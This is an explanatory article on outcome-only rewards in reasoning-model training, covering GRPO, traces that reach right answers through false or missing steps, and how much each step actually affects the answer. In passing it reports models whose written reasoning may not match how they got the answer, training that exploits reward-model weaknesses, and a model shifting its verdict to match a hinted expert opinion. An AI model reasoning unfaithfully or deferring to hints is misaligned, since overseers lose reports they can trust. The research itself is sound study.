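# What intermediate reasoning steps mean when only the final mathematical answer is rewarded

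## What does a reward on the final answer check, and what does it leave unchecked?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. On a mathematics problem, it may restate the question, try a substitution, prove a lemma, split the problem into cases, or abandon one approach for another. Everything it writes before the final answer is called the chain of thought, reasoning trace or trace. The steps of a trace are the units a mathematician would pick out in it, such as a lemma, a calculation, a supposition or a case.

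A model's reasoning traces look like human rough work, and people tend to read them that way. However, much of the training that produces them rewards the model only when its final answer matches the known solution, and doesn't score the intermediate steps separately. This raises questions for both machine learning and the philosophy of language. Do the intermediate steps mean anything, in the sense that each could be true or false? If they do, could that meaning come from how the steps help the model reach right answers?

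### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a scoring rule gives it a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this applies to a language model token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. A trace is therefore a sequence of choices, often thousands of them, and the reward may come only at the end.

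Mathematics problems with known answers suit this method because a short program can do the marking. Researchers call the arrangement reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for a problem whose reference answer is a:

R = 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to a, and R = 0 otherwise.

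A reward on the final answer, called an outcome reward, depends only on whether that answer is right. Two responses with the same final answer get the same reward, even if the reasoning is sound in one and confused in the other.

A process reward, by contrast, scores each step of the trace, using either a human marker or a second model trained for the purpose. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), step labels often reveal errors that nobody could detect from the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) pointed out early on that a model can write out every step and still have only its answer marked, so making a model show its working does not by itself amount to process feedback.

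### How one mark reaches every token

A single 1 or 0 at the end of a response has to turn into an adjustment for each of its tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that many open recipes have since adopted, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of responses, and the marking program gives each one a reward. The algorithm then compares every response with its group:

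Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, Aᵢ, is the response advantage. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of response i the same advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each token of a right response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It limits the size of each update by capping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and by adding a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

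*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate varies with the definition of the standard deviation. When two of eight responses are right, the sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives about +1.62 for each right response and −0.54 for each wrong one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does not divide by the standard deviation, so the numbers become +0.75 and −0.25. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing produces larger advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because their standard deviation is small. A single right response in eight gets about +2.65, while four right responses in eight get +1 each. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews a number of such refinements and finds that they still rely primarily on the reward for the final outcome.

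Although every token in a response gets the same advantage, training can strengthen some phrases more than others. If all eight responses open with the same stock sentence, that sentence receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, and the pushes roughly cancel, since the responses also differ in length and in what follows. A lemma that occurs in both right responses and one wrong one receives a total of 3.46 − 0.58, or about +2.9, so the model becomes more likely to write it. Over many groups, training therefore tends to strengthen whatever appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones. A lemma's truth affects this process only to the extent that true lemmas lead to right answers more often.

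### Three ways to arrive at 3

In the problem "find the least value of |x−1| + |x−4|", the expression is the sum of the distances from x to 1 and from x to 4 on the number line, and its least value is 3. The three traces below all end with that answer.

Trace A covers every case. For x below 1, the expression equals 5 − 2x, which is more than 3. For x from 1 to 4, it equals (x − 1) + (4 − x) = 3. For x above 4, it equals 2x − 5, which is also more than 3. So the minimum is 3.

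Trace B begins with the lemma that the minimum occurs only at 2.5, the midpoint of 1 and 4. It then computes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and stops. The lemma is false, because x = 2 also gives 1 + 2 = 3, as does every other point between 1 and 4.

Trace C matches Trace A for x from 1 to 4 and for x above 4, and it gives 3 as the least value, but it omits the case where x is below 1.

All three traces get a reward of 1. If the other five responses in their group of eight have wrong final answers, every token in the three traces gets an advantage of about +1.29, including the tokens of the false lemma in Trace B and the premature conclusion in Trace C.

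More problems of the same kind would not expose the mistake in the lemma. For any two numbers a and b, the midpoint is one of the places where |x−a| + |x−b| takes its least value, so a model that always evaluates the expression there will always get the right answer, even though the lemma is wrong to say "only". Asking how many whole numbers x give the least value would expose the mistake, because a model that relied on the lemma would answer none, when the right answer is four (1, 2, 3 and 4). The gap in Trace C is similar. It does no harm in the original problem, but if 3|x| is added to the expression, the same two cases give a minimum of 6, while x = 0, in the neglected region, gives 5.

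An outcome reward checks the working only indirectly, by penalising faulty steps when they lead to a wrong answer on a training problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* argues that incorrect reasoning usually prevents a correct answer in mathematics, more than in other domains, so rewarding outcomes should have a comparatively strong effect on the reasoning too. But some solutions reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) named these false positives as the main drawback of checking final answers, though it granted that its own test set, a collection of competition problems called MATH, arguably over-emphasised them. Their frequency varies considerably with the difficulty of the problems.

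### What published recipes reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known example of this style of training. Its first model, R1-Zero, wrote sixteen responses to each question, and each response received the sum of two rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps, because it had observed that large-scale training exploits their weaknesses. A later stage added a reward computed from the trace, but it measured the proportion of words in the target language, so a false lemma would not have lowered it.

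*DeepSeek-V3.2* still uses a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning tasks, combined with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers code and agent tasks but not mathematics, also computes one advantage per response and spreads it over all the tokens. It acknowledges that outcome rewards can reinforce faulty intermediate behaviour, and partially remedies this by giving flagged passages no credit in a successful response and a heavier penalty in a failed one. However, the flags mark malformed markup and invalid tool calls, which are much easier for a rule to detect than a mistaken inference.

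Training models to write proofs has required a bigger change, since a theorem to prove often has no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also object to final-answer rewards because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. They trained a second model as a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof and assigns 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamental flaw. That score is the reward for the model that writes proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed this design in the reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's olympiad system. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

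A whole-proof score fits neither definition neatly. It depends on the quality of the steps, so it is not an outcome reward, but it is a single number for the entire proof and does not identify the faulty line. It covers only the proof the verifier receives, not any thinking that came before it. The verifier can also be wrong. In the olympiad run, the model-based scores totaled about 32 points, and Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole discrepancy with the official score to Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Two separate model-based evaluations made the same mistake, which suggests a shared blind spot and not just noise.

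Other recent work checks more of the reasoning. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a model to grade the reasoning text, partly on whether it justifies the answer without unsupported jumps. Trace C ought to lose points for this. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on competition problems but adds an environment for formal proof verification, where a program such as the proof assistant Lean can check each step. These checks are additions to outcome rewards, however. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe the reward in prominent published recipes as primarily outcome-based, and report that the ones they discuss, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, don't use step-level feedback.

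### Valid, useful, faithful, contentful

Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming that a trace is a valid derivation, or a faithful record of how the model got its answer, just because it helps the model. Whether a step has any content at all is a separate question, and all of these are easy to confuse.

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Every step in Trace A is valid, and the lemma in Trace B is not. Every statement in Trace C is true, but its last line is invalid because the earlier steps don't rule out a value of x below 1.

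A step is useful if it raises the chance of success. Its step advantage is the change it makes in the probability of success, compared with an average continuation from the same point. Suppose a model reaches 3 in half of its attempts from the bare problem, but in nine out of ten once it has written the midpoint lemma. The lemma then has a step advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. So a step can be false but useful, or true but with a step advantage of about zero, like a correct remark that leads nowhere. The response advantage in GRPO does not separate these cases, because it assigns the same number to every step in a response.

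A trace is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. A model might have learned that the least sum of distances to two points is the distance between them, computed 4 − 1 = 3 at once, and only then written Trace A, which would be valid but unfaithful. Trace B, despite its false lemma, might accurately describe what another model did. We cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful, so experimenters have to intervene. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. After outcome-based training of a small open model, the trace had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 reasoning tasks. This tests only one part of faithfulness, because a trace can influence the answer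 and still misdescribe how it does so.

Content is what a sentence or state represents, and so what allows it to be correct or incorrect. Philosophers distinguish content from its vehicle, the physical or textual item that carries it. In a reasoning model, the vehicle could be text in the trace or a pattern of activation, meaning the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. Different vehicles can have the same content, as with "the minimum occurs only at 2.5" and "no point other than 2.5 gives the least value, and 2.5 does." A vehicle can also have no content. If a model did better after writing a row of dots because the extra tokens gave it more room to compute, the dots would be useful but neither true nor false.

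Whether the lemma has a truth condition is a different question from whether it is true. A truth condition is the condition under which a sentence or belief is true. Read as English, the lemma in Trace B is true if the expression takes its least value at 2.5 and nowhere else. That condition does not hold, so the lemma is false. Calling it false presupposes that it has a truth condition, so a false lemma has as much content as a true one.

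A reader who takes a model's reasoning steps in their ordinary English sense can fairly safely treat them as true or false, but it is less clear what justifies attributing that sense to the model's own use of the words. On problems with two distances, one model might write the false sentence "the minimum occurs only at the midpoint", another might write the true sentence "the minimum occurs at the midpoint", and a third might treat either string as a cue, neither true nor false, to substitute 2.5. All three will get the same answers and the same rewards. On these problems, then, the reward cannot determine which reading is correct, as it would have to if it were the only source of the words' meaning.

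## How often does a right answer come with wrong steps?

Traces B and C earned full reward despite a false lemma and a missing case, but they are invented examples. To find out how often models write such traces, researchers have to check the steps separately from the answer. A human expert or another model has to read traces written in ordinary English, and both make mistakes. So some researchers use problems where a program can check both the steps and the answer.

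### Word problems with a known solution path

iGSM is a synthetic benchmark of word problems in the style of grade-school mathematics. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others, in a dependency graph. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

One problem that Puduppully and colleagues use as an illustration concerns manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. How many organs does a salt marsh have? The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which a solver should ignore. The reference trace assigns a letter to each quantity:

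- w = 18 (ilea per manatee)
- A = 3 + w = 21 (manatees per marsh)
- Q = A = 21 (salivary glands per manatee)
- m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 (organs per manatee)
- z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 (organs per marsh)

A program then runs four checks on any trace a model writes. The trace must define every name before using it, compute each quantity from exactly the inputs in the dependency graph, get the arithmetic right, and finish by defining the quantity in the question. A trace that passes all four counts as valid. The program separately compares the final answer with the true value.

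Suppose a model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. It has added the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, a meaningless sum. But A and Q are both 21, so the sum is still 16 and the final answer still 14. An outcome reward and an arithmetic check would both miss the mistake. The dependency check catches it because it tests which quantities a step uses, regardless of their values. If each manatee had 5 salivary glands instead of 21, the right step would give 5 + 18 = 0 and a final answer of 0, while the wrong step would still give 16 and 14.

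Failing this step is harsh, though. The problem makes Q equal to A, so a person who had just written Q = A could defend A + w as substituting one equal quantity for another. That defence works if a valid step is one that follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The dependency check is stricter, so it will fail some steps that a mathematician would accept.

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter language models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, some longer than any in training.

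| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 (98.8%) | 20 (0.5% of right answers) |
| 20 | 3,410 (83.3%) | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 (58.0%) | 750 (31.6%) |

Almost all right answers came with a valid trace on problems with 15 operations, but at 23 operations nearly a third came with an invalid one, even though the model had never seen an invalid trace in training. Doubling the length of training barely changed these results.

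Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, the program could not parse 352, for instance because they used an undefined symbol, and another 14 misused a name. None contained an arithmetic error. The remaining 384 looked sound on their own and failed only when compared with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result, as in the manatee example. In 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake. In another 20, the wrong value was carried through to the final calculation but did not change the answer. For example, one trace put the number of animals in a park at 15 when it was 6. The answer was 9 times the difference between that number plus 5 and the number itself, which is 9 × 5 = 22 (modulo 23) for any number of animals.

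If we excuse all 234 same-value cases, the share of right answers with invalid traces falls from 31.6% to about 22%, and most of the remaining invalid traces did not parse. Lucky answers are also easier to get on this benchmark than in ordinary mathematics. A zero anywhere in a chain of products makes every later product zero, so about 15% of problems have the answer 0.

Valid traces were still more likely to end in the right answer. At 23 operations, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid ones. The other 6% counted as valid despite their wrong answers because the program does not check how a step combines its inputs. In one, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile.

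### Traces from the wrong problem

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on problems with the right answers but with traces taken from unrelated problems. When asked how many bones a shark has, one of these models wrote a few lines about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value 0, and then correctly answered 11. These models never produced a valid trace, but they correctly answered about 82% of problems within the training range.

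Most of that success came from short problems. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with 15 operations and 16 to 18% of those beyond the training range, which is barely better than always answering 0. A model that had learned to give the answer with no trace scored 87.6% within the training range, so the irrelevant traces did not help. A network this size can solve short problems internally, whatever it writes beforehand.

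Scrambling part of a trace had a different effect. The researchers took the first 10% of each trace's sentences, rounded to whole sentences, and put their tokens in random order, which scrambled about a fifth of the text. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, with 99.9% right within the training range and 60.1% at 23 operations, against 100% and 58.0%. None of its traces passed the checks. With 30% scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was still 74.9%, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no trace. The traces helped even though none was a valid derivation. However, one scrambled sentence at the start is enough to make a trace fail, and the later sentences were still well formed. With all the sentences scrambled, accuracy fell below that of the model with no trace.

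The same study found that short solutions without unnecessary steps are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The ordinary model almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. But models trained on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem learned to do the same, and only 40% of their traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps.

### Mazes and questions about text

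*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on mazes. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Each trace logged the cells the algorithm had considered, with their coordinates and costs. A program could replay this log and find any illegal move, such as stepping into a wall, or any mismatch between the log and the final path.

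On mazes without loops, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. On mazes with randomly placed walls, a separate model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. As in iGSM, this share was lower on harder problems. In a smaller experiment on loop-free mazes, it fell from 87.9% within the training range to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

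Swapped traces did much better here than in iGSM. On loop-free mazes, a model trained on traces from other mazes reached 83.3% accuracy, against 79.9% with the right traces and 10.0% with no traces. On the second type of maze, accuracy was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first dropped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, which suggests that a consistent format mattered more than a relevant trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest the two studies' results may differ because longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a grid of fixed size.

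The maze study also trained its models with reinforcement learning (GRPO), which brings the setup closer to how reasoning models learn. The effect depended on the type of maze. For the loop-free model, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct paths with valid traces stayed around 97 to 98%. For the other model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with valid traces therefore fell from about 46% of all mazes to about 39%, so the whole gain in accuracy came from correct paths with invalid traces.

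In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied question answering with pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A typical question lists a person's jobs with dates and asks which employer overlapped with another. The trace names the type of question, then quotes the relevant fact, and a program can check both steps. For each question, the researchers built a correct trace and an incorrect one, with the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, and followed both with the right answer.

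On the job-history questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% with no traces. But correct traces did better than incorrect ones on a set of real search queries (26.3% against 20.3%) and with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 82.0% with correct traces, 79.3% with incorrect ones and 82.9% with none. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, 71.5% of all cases had a right answer with a wrong trace.

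Part of this gap arises because the task has little need for a trace. In one example, the model mislabelled the time relation in its first step but still quoted the right employer. Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were statistically independent in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant link, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

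All of these models are small by current standards. They learned to write traces by imitating examples, and only part of the maze study added GRPO. The experiments show that a right answer can come with invalid steps, especially on problems harder than those in training, but they can't establish how often this happens in frontier models trained on outcome rewards.

### Large reasoning models

The first comparisons on large models found large gaps between how often the answer was right and how often the steps were right too. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 new olympiad-level inequalities. Many of the problems asked for the best possible constant in an inequality, similar to the least value in the running example. One model judged the answer, and four other judges checked the steps for logical gaps, unjustified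 approximations, calculation errors and conclusions based on a few example values. OpenAI's o1 found the right answer 62.5% of the time but passed all five judges only 8.0% of the time. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%. Trying a few values often reveals the best constant, so these answers are probably easier to guess than most. The judges also made mistakes, and the one that checked calculations agreed with human labels in only 71% of cases.

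Those results are from June 2025, and proof-writing has improved greatly since then. MathArena, an evaluation platform at ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT, tests models both on problems with final answers and on full proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the platform, the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on its proofs. A year later, the scores on the new olympiad, after human review, looked like this:

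| Model | Final-answer problems | 2026 olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The two columns cover different problems, and the olympiad has only six, so we can't subtract one from the other to get a rate of bad reasoning. But the strongest model no longer seems worse at justifying answers than at finding them.

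MathArena also asks models to prove statements that its researchers have altered to make them false. Any supposed proof of such a statement must contain at least one bad step. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the olympiad proofs, but it wrote supposed proofs for 62% of the false statements. GPT-5.5 did so for 28%.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, come closer to measuring both answers and justifications on the same problems. They gave models 382 competition problems with known answers, and counted a solution only if it had the right answer and a complete justification. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of them, so at most 6.6% of its solutions could have had a right answer with an incomplete justification, barring errors by the model that did the marking. The same calculation isn't very informative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on 60.7%, because we don't know how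 many of its failures had wrong answers. Asking for much shorter proofs lowered the models' scores by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because they skipped important steps or asserted them without proof.

The newest olympiad results use even stricter marking. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, with a marking scheme that gives a proof 7 points if it is complete and 0 if it leaves any essential step unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems by this standard, while all eighteen runs with weaker models failed on Problem 3.

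Reasoning traces can be messier than finished proofs. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined traces by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on problems from AIME 2026. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per trace with a right answer, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 per trace with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces were not used to derive the final answer. Outside mathematics, right answers can depend even less on right steps. In *GRACE* (2026), where models had to reason from a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that departed from the text still reached the right answer. Some of the models had relied on background knowledge that happened to agree with the text, and others had corrected themselves.

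*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed look at frontier models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, for a total of 237 solutions. AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists independently did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

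Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on that step in only two of them. Eight of the errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were mistakes in calculation or algebra that did not affect the requested result. These counts are uncertain because the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 labels. They also exclude omitted proofs, although such gaps matter in mathematics. By these rules, the false lemma in Trace B would be an error, but the missing case in Trace C would not.

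In one of the two serious cases, the model had to count the eigenvalues of a physical system that lie below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. The other question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered that it falls, but gave as its reason that the amplitude falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

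## How much does each step change the answer?

In the physics study, people and models read each solution and judged whether its argument depended on a false step. Researchers can also measure a step's effect by rerunning the model. They cut a trace off before the step, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches a given answer. Then they include the step and count again. If the count changes, the step has changed how likely the model is to reach that answer, whether or not the step is true.

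### Value before and after a step

The problem together with the steps written so far is called a prefix, s. The value of the prefix, V(s), is the probability that the model succeeds if it continues from s in its usual way. If a is the next step, Q(s, a) is the probability of success once the model has written a. In these terms, the step advantage is:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

These probabilities depend on every continuation the model might write, so they can't be read directly off the model, but sampling can estimate them. For example, if 25 of 50 responses to the bare problem are right, and 45 of 50 continuations from the midpoint lemma are right, the lemma's estimated advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The value after one step is also the value before the next, so a trace of 200 steps needs 201 sets of samples, not 400.

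V(s) is the average value of everything the model might write next, weighted by how likely each option is. The advantages of those options therefore average to zero under the same weights, and a step can have a positive advantage only if the model might have written something worse. The advantages along one trace add up to its final value minus its initial value. If a model solves a problem in nine attempts out of ten, the advantages in a successful trace add up to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, however long the trace is.

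"Success" can mean reaching the correct answer or reaching the answer the model gave. The two are the same when the model was right and can differ sharply when it was wrong. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers give the least value. The correct answer is four, but the model writes the midpoint lemma and answers "none". Before the lemma, 30 of 50 continuations gave four and 10 gave "none". After it, 5 of 50 gave four and 40 gave "none". The lemma's advantage is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 towards the correct answer and 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 towards the model's own. The first number measures whether the step was useful, and the second, called self-advantage, measures how far the step explains what the model did.

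### Few steps move the answer much

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) made these measurements at every step of several thousand responses. They took 30 problems from each of six sets: the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 AMC competition, MATH, and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Three sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each problem ten times with thinking mode off, which gives a shorter solution without the long preliminary trace. The smallest model also ran with thinking on, but only for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K, and the researchers dropped the 19% of those responses that were longer than 600 steps. They treated each block of text between blank lines as a step and drew 50 samples from each prefix.

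With 50 samples per prefix, a comparison of two neighbouring prefixes can reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more when the value is near 0.5. Du and colleagues therefore looked for stretches of the trace where the value stayed level, pooled the samples in each stretch, and searched for jumps between them. A level stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 samples. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it moved the value up or down by more than 0.1, and if they could locate the change at that one step. When they repeated the analysis on separate halves of the samples, 97 to 99% of the consequential steps found in one half replicated in the other, compared with 10 to 36% for a simple step-by-step test.

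One of their examples, a trace for a competition geometry problem, contains two self-checks that look alike. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This step didn't change its probability of reaching the final answer, which was correct. In the second, 85 steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It found a wrong sign there, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

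Consequential steps are rare. For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking off and about 0.5% with thinking on. Thinking traces are much longer, so the difference per response is smaller, at roughly 1.3 consequential steps with thinking off and 0.8 with it on, though these figures come from different mixes of problems. With thinking off, the most common consequential steps in correct responses were self-checks and expressions of doubt. In incorrect responses, the most common was the step that gave the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of working towards it.

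The other 98% or more may still have affected the answer. If each of twenty steps raises the probability of an answer by 0.03, the model can go from doubt to near certainty without any single step being consequential. Such gradual rises are common in thinking traces. When the thinking model reached a wrong answer, its probability of giving that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases, and a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24%.

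Du and colleagues also sorted responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed over the response. They counted a prefix as high if at least 32 of 50 samples continued from it succeeded, enough to be confident that the model was more likely than not to succeed from there. The share of responses that were high from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and the largest model. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins.

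The value at the first step is the model's chance of success when it still has its whole trace to write. A high value means the model will almost certainly reach the correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model could do so without the trace. Similarly, someone about to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper is very likely to succeed but still needs the paper to do it.

A hint in the prompt can also settle the answer early. In a test of moral judgement, the 1.7-billion-parameter model read 100 anecdotes and decided whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the share of cases in which the model reached the expert's verdict rose from 37% to 95%. The model wrote almost as many sentences of deliberation with the hint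 as without it.

### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues then tested whether four language models with up to 32 billion parameters could pick out the consequential steps. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step being judged. On a standard retrieval score, random guessing would get about 0.02, and a perfect judge would get only about 0.6 because the labels are noisy. The best untrained judge scored 0.065.

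Training the judges on measured values helped, mostly with incorrect responses. In incorrect responses, 55 to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. In correct responses, only 8 to 16% were, against a limit of 72%. Part of the difference may come from the final-answer steps, which are often consequential in incorrect responses and easy to spot.

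Stronger judges might do better, but they would probably still have some difficulty, because a step's advantage depends on what else the model would have written, and the finished trace doesn't show the alternatives. For example, correcting a sign error greatly raises the chance of a correct answer if the model usually misses the error, but not if it always catches it a few lines later.

### Steps with almost no effect

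According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps in large open models had minimal causal impact on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. The figures come from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025). They added small random errors to the numbers in a step, then made the model answer at once by appending "The final result is". They measured how much the errors changed the probability of the answer the model had given after its full trace.

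They measured the effect of an error in each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in the earlier steps too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in the answer's probability. Suppose a step repeats an earlier calculation as a check. With the earlier steps intact, an error in the check might lower the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94. With errors in the earlier steps, it might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. The check was unnecessary when the earlier steps were correct, but the model could rely on it when they were wrong.

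Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 30% of steps were decorative for Nemotron 3 Super, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these steps were self-checks, where the model wrote a correct check after corrupted working but still gave the answer that followed from that working. When the researchers adjusted the model's activations during the check, it used the check and recovered the right answer in up to about half of these cases.

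These results are compatible with the much smaller share of consequential steps in the Qwen3 experiments. The threshold is 0.1 for consequential steps and 0.005 for decorative ones, so a step that shifts the probability by 0.03 is neither. Most steps in most traces probably fall between these thresholds.

Forcing an immediate answer may also miss the value of a step that introduces a useful substitution, because the model hasn't yet worked out the consequences. The step would count as decorative even if every later step built on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tended to score higher. They also showed that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring ones quickly reduced it. But the remaining steps had already incorporated whatever the removed ones contributed.

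A stronger test is to train a model to write less. After training on 300 traces with their low-scoring half removed, a 30-billion-parameter model used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar result using another measure, the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after each chunk of text. Only 4% of chunks had a gain above 0.5, which multiplies the probability of a one-token answer by at least 1.65, and long traces had a smaller share of these chunks. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a length penalty mainly on low-gain chunks, its traces became 64% shorter and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Much of the original text was therefore unnecessary, at least once the models had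 learned to work without it.

### Deleting, corrupting and resampling

Researchers often describe all these experiments as measuring a step's importance, but they compare the step with different things.

| Method | What replaces the step | Why an effect may be near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Nothing; the other steps stay | Other steps contain the same information |
| Corrupting | The same step with an error in it | The model ignores the step or notices the error |
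| Resampling | Whatever the model would normally write there | The model would probably have done as well anyway |

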